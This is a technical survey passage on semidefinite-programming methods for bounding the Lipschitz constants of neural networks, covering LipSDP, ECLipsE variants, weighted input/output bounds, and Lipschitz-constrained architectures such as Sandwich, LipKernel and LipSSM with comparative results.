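LipSDP has three variants: LipSDP-Network, which uses the pairwise terms, LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one per layer. Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE*, point out that only LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer give valid upper bounds. The same error invalidates all but one setting of a later method, Chordal-LipSDP. Early reports that LipSDP-Network is almost exact are therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, because a method whose estimates can fall below the true constant will naturally look tight.

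### Passing a matrix from layer to layer

For a deeper network, let h₀ = x and h_k = φ(W_{k−1}h_{k−1} + b_{k−1}) for the hidden layers k = 1, …, l − 1, and let the output be W_{l−1}h_{l−1} + b_{l−1}. Each hidden layer gets its own diagonal Λ_k and a matrix X_k that measures changes in its neurons. With X₀ = R and X_l = Q, the conditions are

[X_{k−1}, −W_{k−1}ᵀΛ_k; −Λ_kW_{k−1}, 2Λ_k − X_k] ⪰ 0 for every hidden layer, and

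X_{l−1} ⪰ W_{l−1}ᵀQW_{l−1} for the output layer.

The argument for one hidden layer shows that each LMI makes its layer incrementally dissipative, meaning that ‖Δh_{k−1}‖²_{X_{k−1}} − ‖Δh_k‖²_{X_k} ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities cancels every intermediate term and leaves ‖Δx‖²_R − ‖Δy‖²_Q ≥ 0, which is the weighted condition.

The layer conditions are together equivalent to a single large LMI for the whole network. Adding the layer matrices, each in its own position, cancels the X_k and gives the matrix of the large LMI. Conversely, whenever the large LMI has a solution, suitable X_k exist because each layer interacts only with its neighbours.

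The LMIs also prove the bound of 1 found earlier for f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5, and this network is small enough to check by hand. Pauli and colleagues, who construct it to fit the cosine function, write its weights as W₀ = [−1; −1] and W₁ = [−1, 1]. Choose Q = R = 1, Λ = I and

X₁ = W₁ᵀW₁, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The output condition then holds with equality. In the hidden layer's LMI, −W₀ᵀΛ is (1, 1), and both rows of 2Λ − X₁ are (1, 1). The 3 × 3 matrix consists of ones, so its quadratic expression is (Δx + Δh₁ + Δh₂)², which is never negative. This proves a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The steepest slope of f is about 0.93, so the bound is 7% too high. The product of spectral norms gives a bound of 2.

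The bound improves only because X₁ need not be a multiple of the identity. If it had to be, the output condition would require X₁ ⪰ 2I, and the best bound obtainable from the hidden layer's LMI would again be 2.

Pauli and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. They start from a unit circle of input changes and enclose the possible changes in the hidden layer in either an ellipse or a circle, chosen to make the final output circle as small as possible. The ellipse gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 and the circle gives a bound of almost 2.

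### Finding the best R

R enters the LMI linearly, so it can be a decision variable, and minimising trace(R), or trace(CR) for a chosen positive definite matrix C, is an SDP. The resulting R is valid for every pair of inputs, unlike a Lipschitz matrix fitted to sampled gradients.

Maximising the volume of the perturbation ellipsoid means minimising det(R), which is not a convex problem in R but becomes convex in the inverses P = R⁻¹ and T = Λ⁻¹. The conversion uses the Schur complement: if A is positive definite, [A, B; Bᵀ, D] is positive semidefinite exactly when D − BᵀA⁻¹B is. Applied to the one-layer LMI, this gives

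2Λ − W₁ᵀQW₁ − ΛW₀PW₀ᵀΛ ⪰ 0.

Multiplying by T on both sides turns this into 2T − TW₁ᵀQW₁T − W₀PW₀ᵀ ⪰ 0, and using the Schur complement in the other direction gives

[2T − W₀PW₀ᵀ, TW₁ᵀ; W₁T, Q⁻¹] ⪰ 0.

This is linear in P and T, and log det(P) is concave, so standard convex solvers can maximise it. If W₀ sends some direction to zero, the network's output doesn't change along that direction and the volume has no maximum. An upper limit such as P ⪯ κI fixes this.

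The two-neuron ReLU network that earlier illustrated weighted 1-norms makes a good test. Its first matrix has rows (4, −1) and (−1, 1), and its second is (1, 2). For any network with a single output, Q = 1 and W₁ = wᵀ, the smallest R for a given Λ is

R = ½W₀ᵀΛW₀ + ggᵀ/(4 − 2s), where g = W₀ᵀw and s = Σwᵢ²/λᵢ < 2.

Minimising the trace gives λ ≈ (1.11, 6.50) and an R with rows (16.27, −3.42) and (−3.42, 4.83). Maximising the area gives λ = (1.5, 6) and an R with rows (18, −4.5) and (−4.5, 4.5). The table compares the bounds on the change in output for four input steps.

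| Bound | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 9.62 | 9.62 | 13.61 | 13.61 |
| SDP, scalar constant | 4.12 | 4.12 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| SDP, smallest trace | 4.03 | 2.20 | 3.78 | 5.29 |
| SDP, largest area | 4.24 | 2.12 | 3.67 | 5.61 |
| Largest actual change | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The scalar SDP gives the exact Lipschitz constant, √17 ≈ 4.12, but this is twice the largest actual change along the second axis. Both choices of R give much tighter bounds along that axis. The weighted 1-norm bound is exact along both axes but gives 6 for both diagonal steps.

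### What the relaxation loses

This example also shows how much of the error comes from the SDP. The network has four on/off patterns, with gradients (0, 0), (4, −1), (−2, 2) and (2, 1). Of all matrices R valid for these gradients, the one with rows (16, −4) and (−4, 4) has both the smallest trace and the largest area. The SDP's area-maximising R is exactly 9/8 times this matrix, so its bounds are 6% too high in every direction. They are too high because the LMI must hold for every Δx and Δh, including pairs that satisfy the weighted sum of the slope inequalities but violate one of them.

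A larger loss can come from ignoring the biases, which don't appear in the LMI. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two neurons are never both active, but the slope inequalities allow both slopes to be 1 at once, which would give W₁W₀ = 2. The SDP bound is therefore 2, no better than the product of spectral norms.

For the same reason, no method that relies only on slopes in [0, 1] can prove a bound smaller than the spectral norm of the product W_{l−1}⋯W₀. Fazlyab and colleagues treat this norm as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. That is correct if some input gives every neuron a slope of 1, but the example shows that it can fail otherwise. A LipSDP bound close to this norm is nearly the best that can be proved from slope information alone, but the true constant may be smaller.

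### Cross terms and local slopes

Hashemi and colleagues replace the weighted condition with any quadratic inequality between input and output changes. For one hidden layer and the constraint −ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔxᵀSΔy + ΔxᵀRΔx ≥ 0, the derivation leads to

[R, SW₁ − W₀ᵀΛ; (SW₁ − W₀ᵀΛ)ᵀ, 2Λ − W₁ᵀQW₁] ⪰ 0.

Setting S = 0 recovers the weighted LMI, so this method accepts general Q and R as published.

The cross term lets the LMI distinguish f from −f, which Q and R alone cannot do. For example, setting Q = R = 0 and S = 1 expresses that f never decreases. For a single neuron w₁φ(w₀x), the top-left entry of the matrix is then zero, so the off-diagonal entry w₁ − w₀λ must also be zero. If both weights are nonzero, some λ ≥ 0 achieves this exactly when they have the same sign.

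Since Q, S and R all enter linearly, they can be unknowns too. Hashemi and colleagues use this to analyse a linear system with a neural controller. They search for a matrix that makes a weighted distance from equilibrium shrink at every step, and for the multipliers needed to prove that it does.

The method also tightens bounds that are loose because they ignore biases. Given a region of inputs, it computes an interval that contains each neuron's input, then uses it to narrow the range of slopes each activation function can have. Near x = 3, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has one neuron that is always on and one that is always off, so the bound falls from 2 to the correct value of 1.

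The certificate holds only if the perturbation ellipsoid lies inside the region used to compute the slopes. If the optimisation also chooses R, it may stretch the ellipsoid beyond that region, so the user must constrain R or check the ellipsoid afterwards.

### Convolution and pooling

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. A convolution is a linear map, so the user could write it as one large matrix and use the LMI for ordinary layers. But for a 32 × 32 image with 16 input channels and 32 output channels, that LMI would have 49,152 rows.

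Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, avoid this by treating the convolution as a system that moves across the image and remembers recent pixels. Its memory z and output v satisfy z[i + 1] = Az[i] + Bu[i] and v[i] = Cz[i] + Du[i] + b, and the activation then acts on v. For signals in one dimension, A and B only shift old inputs through the memory, and C and D contain the kernel. Images need one memory for each direction. The layer's condition becomes

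[P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB, −CᵀΛ; −BᵀPA, X₋ − BᵀPB, −DᵀΛ; −ΛC, −ΛD, 2Λ − X] ⪰ 0,

where X₋ comes from the previous layer and X goes to the next. The additional unknown P measures the stored quantity from Willems's definition of dissipativity. For a 3 × 3 kernel and the same channels, this LMI has 144 rows, whatever the size of the image.

The condition is exact for a one-dimensional kernel with two weights, K₀ and K₁. In this case A = 0, B = 1, C = K₁ and D = K₀, and all the unknowns are numbers. The best choices of P and Λ give X = X₋/(|K₀| + |K₁|)², so the layer multiplies a signal's norm by at most |K₀| + |K₁|. Some long signals come arbitrarily close to this factor. For example, when K₀ = 1 and K₁ = −1, the norm of a long alternating signal almost doubles.

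A pooling layer reduces the size of an image by replacing each block of pixels with its average or maximum. If the layer has Lipschitz constant ρ_p, the user can combine it with the preceding convolution by changing 2Λ − X to 2Λ − ρ_p²X. For separate blocks of four pixels, ρ_p is 1/2 for the average and 1 for the maximum. Maximum pooling requires a diagonal X because it chooses a pixel separately in each channel, so changes that cancel between channels before pooling may not cancel afterward.

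Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer state their problem for the scalar Lipschitz constant. The version in *LipKernel* accepts Q and R, but for a network that starts with a convolution, R has only one row and column per input channel, and the same R applies at every pixel. Such an R can weight red differently from blue but can't represent how a change in lighting affects neighbouring pixels together. Changing coordinates to handle a general R over all pixels would usually turn the first convolution into an ordinary dense layer, and the small LMI would no longer apply to it. Another option, which takes less computation but gives a looser bound, is to find a channel matrix that, repeated at every pixel, lies below the general R in the Loewner order.

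### Run-times and faster solvers

The time needed to solve the SDP rises quickly with the number of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues measured these times, in seconds, for networks with one hidden layer on a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 200.9 | 146.1 |
| 3,000 | 734.6 | 473.3 |

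LipSDP handles deep networks by cutting them into pieces, bounding the Lipschitz constant of each piece and multiplying the bounds. With pieces of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes on a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons. But every cut replaces the matrix X_k with a multiple of the identity, which loses the directional information that the cosine example relied on.

*ECLipsE* passes the full matrix forward instead. By the Schur complement, once X_{k−1} and Λ_k are known, the largest valid matrix for the next layer is

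X_k = 2Λ_k − Λ_kW_{k−1}X_{k−1}⁻¹W_{k−1}ᵀΛ_k.

Any diagonal Λ_k that keeps X_k positive definite gives a valid bound. The network's squared Lipschitz constant is at most the largest eigenvalue of W_{l−1}X_{l−1}⁻¹W_{l−1}ᵀ, computed at the last layer. Xu and Sivaranjani choose the multipliers Λ_k one layer at a time. For each layer, ECLipsE solves a small SDP that uses the next weight matrix, W_k, and maximises c subject to X_k ⪰ cW_kᵀW_k. ECLipsE-Fast instead sets Λ_k = I/σ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of W_{k−1}X_{k−1}⁻¹W_{k−1}ᵀ. The recursion is exact, but choosing each Λ_k without accounting for all the later layers can make the bound looser.

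For n hidden layers of m neurons, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer exceeded a 15-minute limit at 30 and 50 layers. ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast both handled 100 layers, and their bounds were close to those of LipSDP wherever it finished. ECLipsE handles width less well than depth, and took over 30 minutes for 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast took only 15.6 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons.

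*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) keeps the recursion and derives other formulas for Λ_k. With Γ = W_{k−1}X_{k−1}⁻¹W_{k−1}ᵀ, a multiplier is valid whenever Λ_k⁻¹ − ½Γ is positive definite. ECLipsE-SN multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast choice by a factor c between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-GC sets λᵢ = c/Σⱼ|Γᵢⱼ|, which gives each neuron its own multiplier without computing any eigenvalues. Two other variants rescale Γ or shift its diagonal. No formula always gives the smallest bound, but each takes little enough compute that a user can run them all and keep the smallest result.

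On the two-neuron network, the scalar bounds are as follows.

| Method | Bound on ρ |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 9.62 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 6.94 |
| ECLipsE-SN, c = 1.71 | 5.68 |
| ECLipsE-GC, c = 1.65 | 4.36 |
| ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron | 4.12 |

ECLipsE matches LipSDP here because, with one hidden layer, its only small SDP solves the same problem.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) adds local slopes. As the algorithm moves through the network, the square root of each diagonal entry of Γ gives a Lipschitz bound for the input to one neuron. Multiplying this bound by the radius of the input region limits how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre. The algorithm narrows the neuron's slope range accordingly before choosing Λ_k. Computation time still grows linearly with depth, and for small regions the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at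 the centre. Each step is guaranteed to have a solution only if no neuron's slope range includes both positive and negative values, which excludes GELU neurons whose inputs can cross the function's minimum.

Another approach rewrites the full SDP as an eigenvalue problem, which gradient methods can solve with less memory. The optimum is the same in theory, but convergence can be poor. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, one such solver, LipDiff, returned bounds 10 to 100 times the product of spectral norms even for networks of moderate size.

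Even when the solver converges, numerical error may leave the returned matrix with a slightly negative smallest eigenvalue, say −τ, and then the proof fails. For a network with one hidden layer, replacing R with R + τ(1 + ‖W₀‖²)I restores the guarantee, because ‖Δh‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖·‖Δx‖.

### Using general Q and R with these solvers

Most of the fast solvers target the scalar constant and need the rescaling by L_R and L_Q described earlier.

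| Method | Q and R as published | What a general Q and R requires |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | Scalar, with a remark on weighted norms | Put R and Q in the LMI |
| Hashemi and colleagues | General, with a cross term | Nothing |
| Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer | Scalar | Set X₀ = R and X_l = Q |
| *LipKernel* | General, but the same at every pixel for convolutions | Nothing within that restriction |
| ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast | Scalar | Rescale |
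| Syed and Hu | Scalar | Rescale |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Scalar, for chosen inputs and outputs | Rescale |
| Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* | General, with a cross term | Nothing |

For the ECLipsE family, rescaling the input is equivalent to starting the recursion from X₀ = R instead of X₀ = I. If c² is the largest eigenvalue of W_{l−1}X_{l−1}⁻¹W_{l−1}ᵀQ at the end of the recursion, then f is (Q, c²R)-Lipschitz. For ECLipsE-Gen-Local, this also replaces the ball of inputs with the ellipsoid δᵀRδ ≤ ε², so the slopes cover exactly the region required for the certificate.

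A solver that gives loose bounds still gives loose bounds after rescaling. For the two-neuron network and the exact R with rows (16, −4) and (−4, 4), the ideal value of c² is 1, but the full SDP gives 1.125 and ECLipsE-Fast gives about 3.0.

These solvers also require the shape of R as an input and find only a scale factor. Wang and colleagues also find the shape, because they study a network in a feedback loop with a linear system and an uncertain component, and the network's bound has to fit that system. The usual small-gain test replaces the network with its scalar Lipschitz constant, which is fast but leaves out how the directions in the network and the system interact. The full SDP includes this interaction, but its size grows with the total number of neurons.

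The method connects the two parts through an input matrix, an output matrix and a cross term. The small-gain test is the special case in which both matrices are multiples of the identity and there is no cross term. The method starts with an input matrix and runs a fast solver on the rescaled network. It then fixes the multipliers of all but the last layer, optimises the output matrix and cross term, and updates the input matrix. For a network with 50 layers of 100 neurons and 10 signals from the rest of the system, the main LMI has 210 rows instead of 5,010.

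The last step also works without a feedback loop. With the multipliers and Q fixed, a recursion from the output back to the input gives the smallest valid R without solving an SDP. It starts with X_{l−1} = W_{l−1}ᵀQW_{l−1} and continues with

X_{k−1} = W_{k−1}ᵀΛ_k(2Λ_k − X_k)⁻¹Λ_kW_{k−1}.

The recursion can turn a scalar certificate into a weighted one with little extra computation. ECLipsE-Fast proves a scalar bound of 6.94 for the two-neuron network. Rescaling its multiplier to Λ = 2.60I, which corresponds to Q = 1, and running the recursion gives an R with rows (47.3, 6.1) and (6.1, 8.9). For a unit step along the first axis, the bound falls only slightly, from 6.94 to 6.88, but along the second axis it falls to 2.98.

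## Networks built to satisfy a weighted bound

If the smallest R that a solver can prove for a trained network is too large, the user has to retrain the network and hope for a better result. Alternatively, the user can choose Q and R first and train only over networks that satisfy the bound.

Constraining the weights directly is awkward because the allowed set is not convex. For the network x ↦ w₁w₀x, the weight pairs (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both satisfy a Lipschitz bound of 1, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), gives a slope of about 4.5. Early methods made the layer inequalities linear by treating each product ΛW as an unknown. They then kept training inside the allowed set with projections or barrier functions, penalties that grow without limit near the boundary. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, report that these steps become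 a bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) still solves SDPs during training, but rewrites the LipSDP condition to reduce the computation.

Direct parameterisation removes the constraint from the optimisation. The optimiser adjusts variables that can take any real value, and a fixed formula turns them into weights that always satisfy the layer inequalities. Ordinary gradient training then works without modification, and the bound holds from initialisation onwards. As Brau and colleagues point out, regularisation instead relies on the optimiser to find a network with a small Lipschitz constant.

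### A fully connected layer

The formula relies on the Cayley transform. It takes any square matrix Y and any matrix Z with the same number of columns, forms M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ, and returns

U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M) and V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹.

These matrices always satisfy UᵀU + VᵀV = I. Since M + Mᵀ = 2ZᵀZ,

(I − M)ᵀ(I − M) + 4ZᵀZ = I + 2ZᵀZ + MᵀM = (I + M)ᵀ(I + M).

Multiplying on the right by (I + M)⁻¹ and on the left by its transpose gives the result, because I − M and (I + M)⁻¹ commute. The inverse always exists because the symmetric part of I + M is I + ZᵀZ, which is positive definite. If Y and Z are single numbers, then U = (1 − z²)/(1 + z²) and V = 2z/(1 + z²), which is a standard parametrization of a circle.

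Suppose a layer has weight matrix W, and the matrix X₋ = L₋ᵀL₋ measures changes in its input. Pauli and colleagues set

W = √2·Γ⁻¹VᵀL₋ and L = √2·UΓ,

where Γ is a diagonal matrix that training also adjusts. The layer passes L to the next one, which uses it as its own L₋. To check the layer inequality from the previous section, let Λ = Γ² and X = LᵀL. By the Schur complement, the inequality requires

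2Λ − X − ΛWX₋⁻¹WᵀΛ ⪰ 0.

Substituting the formulas turns the left-hand side into 2Γ(I − UᵀU − VᵀV)Γ, which is zero. The layer therefore passes on the largest X that the inequality allows for its Λ, as in the ECLipsE recursion. Because there is no slack, a strict certificate needs a small margin against rounding errors.

U and V have a fixed combined size, so a larger V lets the layer respond more strongly to its input but leaves a smaller U. This makes X smaller and forces the next layer to respond less. For example, setting Y = 0, Z = (−1/√2, −1/√2), Γ = I and L₋ = 1 gives the first-layer weights of the cosine network and the X used to prove its bound of 1.

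A layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons has 10,000 weights, but the free variables Y, Z and Γ contain 20,100 numbers, and the extra freedom determines L.

### Where R and Q enter

The first layer uses L₋ = L_R, where R = L_RᵀL_R. The last layer has no activation, so it has a simpler formula,

W = L_Q⁻¹VᵀL₋, where Q = L_QᵀL_Q.

It satisfies the output condition because WᵀQW = L₋ᵀVVᵀL₋ ⪯ L₋ᵀL₋ = X₋. The inequality holds because UᵀU + VᵀV = I limits every singular value of V to at most 1.

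For the sensors with tolerances of 2 K and 500 Pa, L_R has diagonal entries 0.5 and 0.002. With equal entries in V, a neuron's weight per pascal is therefore 1/250 of its weight per kelvin. For the car's steering angle and cabin temperature, with tolerances of 0.5 degrees and 2 K, L_Q⁻¹ has diagonal entries 0.5 and 2, so it converts outputs measured in tolerances back into degrees and kelvins. R and Q act as fixed linear maps at the two ends of the network, as in the rescaling L_Q⁻¹g(L_R x), and training adjusts everything between them.

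### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester had already published the same formula for fully connected layers with a scalar bound. They proved that it is complete, meaning that a network satisfies the layer inequalities if and only if some choice of the free variables produces its weights. Rescaling extends this result to any Q and R. Training with the formula therefore excludes no network that the SDP could have certified, but it does exclude some that the SDP fails to certify. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but an SDP bound of 2, so the formula can't produce its weights when Q = R = 1.

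A Sandwich layer is a rearrangement of the same network. Instead of passing on the neurons' outputs z, each layer passes on Lz, whose Euclidean length is ‖z‖_X. The layer becomes

h ↦ Lφ(√2·Γ⁻¹Vᵀh + b),

with the activation φ sandwiched between two matrices. Each such layer is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, so programmers can treat it as a separate module. For tanh, Γ changes the height and width of each neuron's curve without making it steeper than 1. For ReLU, a positive Γ cancels out except for its effect on the bias.

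Wang and Manchester fitted networks to a square wave to measure how much of the allowed bound a trained network can use. The wave's jumps are infinitely steep, so a good fit should reach the maximum slope the bound allows. The table gives the steepest slope they found as a share of the bound. Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every vector where possible, AOL rescales each weight matrix to a norm of at most 1, and SLL layers add their input back to their output.

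| Bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

In the Sandwich network with a bound of 1, the product of the spectral norms was 65.9, so the product bound alone would overstate the network's sensitivity by a factor of about 66.

The advantage also appeared on some image datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet at radius 36/255, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 24.7% certified accuracy, compared with 23.0% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion. On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network did slightly better (36.5% against 35.3%) but had nine times as many parameters.

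In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) extend direct parameterisation to residual networks, in which a block of several layers adds its input back to its output. This connection links the first and last parts of the block, so the combined inequality also involves layers that are not neighbours. They factor the inequality's matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular with ones on its diagonal, and keep every block of D positive definite. They report 3% to 13% higher accuracy than SLL on 121 tabular datasets.

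### Parameterising convolution kernels

These formulas can be extended to convolutions in two ways. Sandwich layers use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image into a separate small matrix for each frequency. The layer then applies the Cayley transform to each matrix. For a 32 × 32 image, this takes 544 matrix inversions per layer. Transforming the result back usually gives a kernel as large as the image.

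*LipKernel* instead computes the entries of a small kernel, using the description of a convolution as a system with memory. Recall that the matrices A and B move old inputs through the memory, C and D contain the kernel of a one-dimensional convolution, and P measures the stored quantity. Let K = [C, D], and let F be the part of the layer inequality that involves neither K nor Λ:

F = [P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB; −BᵀPA, X₋ − BᵀPB].

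The inequality then becomes

[F, −KᵀΛ; −ΛK, 2Λ − X] ⪰ 0.

This is the inequality for a fully connected layer, with K in place of W and F in place of X₋, so the same solution works. It gives K = √2·Γ⁻¹VᵀL_F, where F = L_FᵀL_F.

The remaining task is to find a P that makes F positive definite. With T = P⁻¹, this is equivalent to requiring T − ATAᵀ − BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ to be positive definite. Pauli and colleagues set this expression equal to HᵀH + εI, where training adjusts H and ε is a small positive constant. The solution is

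T = Σ Aᵏ(BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI)(Aᵀ)ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum is finite because A only shifts inputs through a finite memory, so its powers eventually become zero. *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (2023) introduced this method for one-dimensional signals.

The kernel with two weights, K₀ for the current input and K₁ for the previous one, shows what H does. Here A = 0 and B = 1, so with X₋ = 1 the formula gives P = 1/(1 + H² + ε), which can take almost any value between 0 and 1. If the layer must not increase a signal's norm, the weights must satisfy K₁²/P + K₀²/(1 − P) ≤ 1. Setting P = 0.5 allows both weights to be 0.5, while P = 0.25 allows K₁ = 0.25 and K₀ = 0.75. Adjusting H during training therefore changes how the layer's sensitivity is divided between the two inputs.

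Images need two memories, one for each direction. The corresponding equation for two-dimensional systems has no general solution, but Pauli and colleagues found a solution for convolutions by arranging the memories so that one doesn't depend on the other. Their algorithm first computes the part of P for the independent memory, then the part for the other.

In this arrangement, A and B also contain part of the kernel. For a 4 × 4 kernel, training adjusts three rows freely, and the Cayley transform produces the fourth. Large values in the free rows make X smaller, so the next layer has to respond less. The method guarantees that the fourth row exists by imposing a condition that is sufficient but not necessary, so it may exclude some valid kernels.

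After training, a LipKernel network is an ordinary convolutional network, so it needs no special software. It also supports zero-padding and pooling. Sandwich convolutions, by contrast, require the image to wrap around at its edges, and their published implementation accepts only image sizes that are powers of two.

Pauli and colleagues compared evaluation times on a laptop for single layers with random weights. LipKernel took from less than 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, depending on the image size and the number of channels. Sandwich and Orthogon, which also uses Fourier transforms and makes each layer orthogonal, took from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds. In a control system, this could mean one update every ten seconds instead of 100 per second. A better implementation might narrow the gap, because part of the Fourier methods' running time comes from matrix inversions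 that a program could do once after training and store.

### LipKernel's results on handwritten digits

Pauli and colleagues trained classifiers with scalar bounds of 1, 2 and 4 on MNIST images enlarged to 32 × 32 pixels. The first architecture has two convolutional layers with 4 × 4 kernels, a stride of 2, and 16 and 32 channels, followed by fully connected layers with 100 and 10 neurons. The table gives averages over three training runs.

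| Bound ρ | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orthogon | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| 1 | Sandwich | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% |
| 2 | Orthogon | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| 2 | Sandwich | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| 4 | Orthogon | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% |
| 4 | Sandwich | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
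| 4 | LipKernel | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% |

Sandwich is the best method in every row group and column. LipKernel beats Orthogon throughout, though by only 0.1 percentage points in the first two columns at a bound of 4. An unconstrained network with a Lipschitz constant of at least 221.7 reached 99.0% ordinary accuracy but had no certificates at any of these radii.

The second architecture moves the kernels one pixel at a time and adds average pooling after each convolution. Sandwich and Orthogon don't support this design, so Pauli and colleagues compared LipKernel with AOL.

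| Bound ρ | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AOL | 88.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 77.2% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 91.7% | 88.0% | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| 2 | AOL | 93.0% | 89.9% | 85.9% | 80.4% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 94.9% | 91.1% | 85.4% | 77.8% |
| 4 | AOL | 95.9% | 92.4% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| 4 | LipKernel | 97.1% | 93.7% | 87.2% | 75.7% |

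LipKernel has higher ordinary accuracy, but AOL certifies more images at the largest radius for bounds of 2 and 4. The sensitivity of the LipKernel networks seems to be further below the bound. With a bound of 4, the largest sensitivity found was 2.46 for LipKernel and 2.94 for AOL. Without pooling, LipKernel reached 3.11.

Pauli and colleagues also attacked the networks. For attacks of size 3 on the first architecture, the unconstrained network kept 59.6% accuracy, while the networks with a bound of 4 kept 54.0% (Sandwich), 46.0% (Orthogon) and 39.7% (LipKernel). The attack probably failed to find the perturbations that would fool the unconstrained network, since a network with a Lipschitz constant above 200 is unlikely to be the most robust of the four.

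### LipSSM: networks with longer memory

A convolution forgets each input after a fixed number of steps. A state-space model can remember inputs indefinitely, because its state feeds back into itself:

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t and y_t = φ(Cx_t + Du_t).

Yoshino and colleagues build *LipSSM* from several such layers. They define the weighted norm of a sequence by ‖u‖²_R = Σ u_tᵀRu_t, and likewise for Q. They require ‖Δy‖_Q ≤ ‖Δu‖_R for any two input sequences, with every state starting at zero. The same R applies at every time step. It can represent errors that are correlated across sensors, but not an error that persists from one step to the next.

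The layer inequality is the same as for a one-dimensional convolution, except that training now also adjusts A and B. This makes it easier to solve. Yoshino and colleagues show that, when 2Λ − X is positive definite, the inequality holds exactly when

A = P^(−1/2)ÃP^(1/2), B = P^(−1/2)B̃X₋^(1/2),
C = G^(−1/2)C̃P^(1/2), D = G^(−1/2)D̃X₋^(1/2),

where G = Λ(2Λ − X)⁻¹Λ and the block matrix [Ã, B̃; C̃, D̃] has a spectral norm of at most 1. P can be any positive definite matrix, so there is no equation to solve for it. A variant of the Cayley transform produces the block matrix as (I + S + Y)⁻¹(I − S − Y), where S is skew-symmetric (Sᵀ = −S) and Y is positive semidefinite.

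The matrix X₋ in the formulas for B and D links each layer to the next. In the first layer it equals R, and in the last layer X equals Q. The last layer also has an activation, so Λ must satisfy 2Λ ⪰ Q. If Q is diagonal, the method uses Q as the lower limit for 2Λ. Otherwise it uses Q's largest eigenvalue times the identity, which guarantees the condition but excludes some valid choices of Λ.

To check the theorem numerically, Yoshino and colleagues set Q = R = I and searched for inputs and parameters that maximize the Jacobian's spectral norm. They tried 16 combinations of one to eight layers and 4 to 32 state variables, with 100 searches for each. The norm never exceeded 1, and the lowest result was 0.996.

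The check supports the guarantee and shows that some LipSSM networks reach the bound. It doesn't show that the bound is tight for a typical trained network, because the search also adjusted the parameters. It also doesn't show an advantage over simpler designs, since a stack of orthogonal layers can reach a bound of 1 too.

Yoshino and colleagues then trained LipSSM and LipKernel to imitate the system

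x_t = αx_{t−1} + u_t, y_t = tanh(x_t),

over 100 time steps. A larger α means a longer memory, and matching the system fully requires a Lipschitz constant of 1/(1 − α). All networks had two layers and a bound of 10, set through R = 100I and Q = I. The LipSSM networks had two state variables per layer. The errors below are normalised mean squared errors.

| α | LipKernel, length 3 | LipKernel, length 7 | LipKernel, length 11 | LipSSM |
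|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2667 | 0.1293 | 0.3085 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.2953 | 0.1754 | 0.3652 | 0.0006 |
| 0.9 | 0.7027 | 0.4304 | 0.5541 | 0.0031 |

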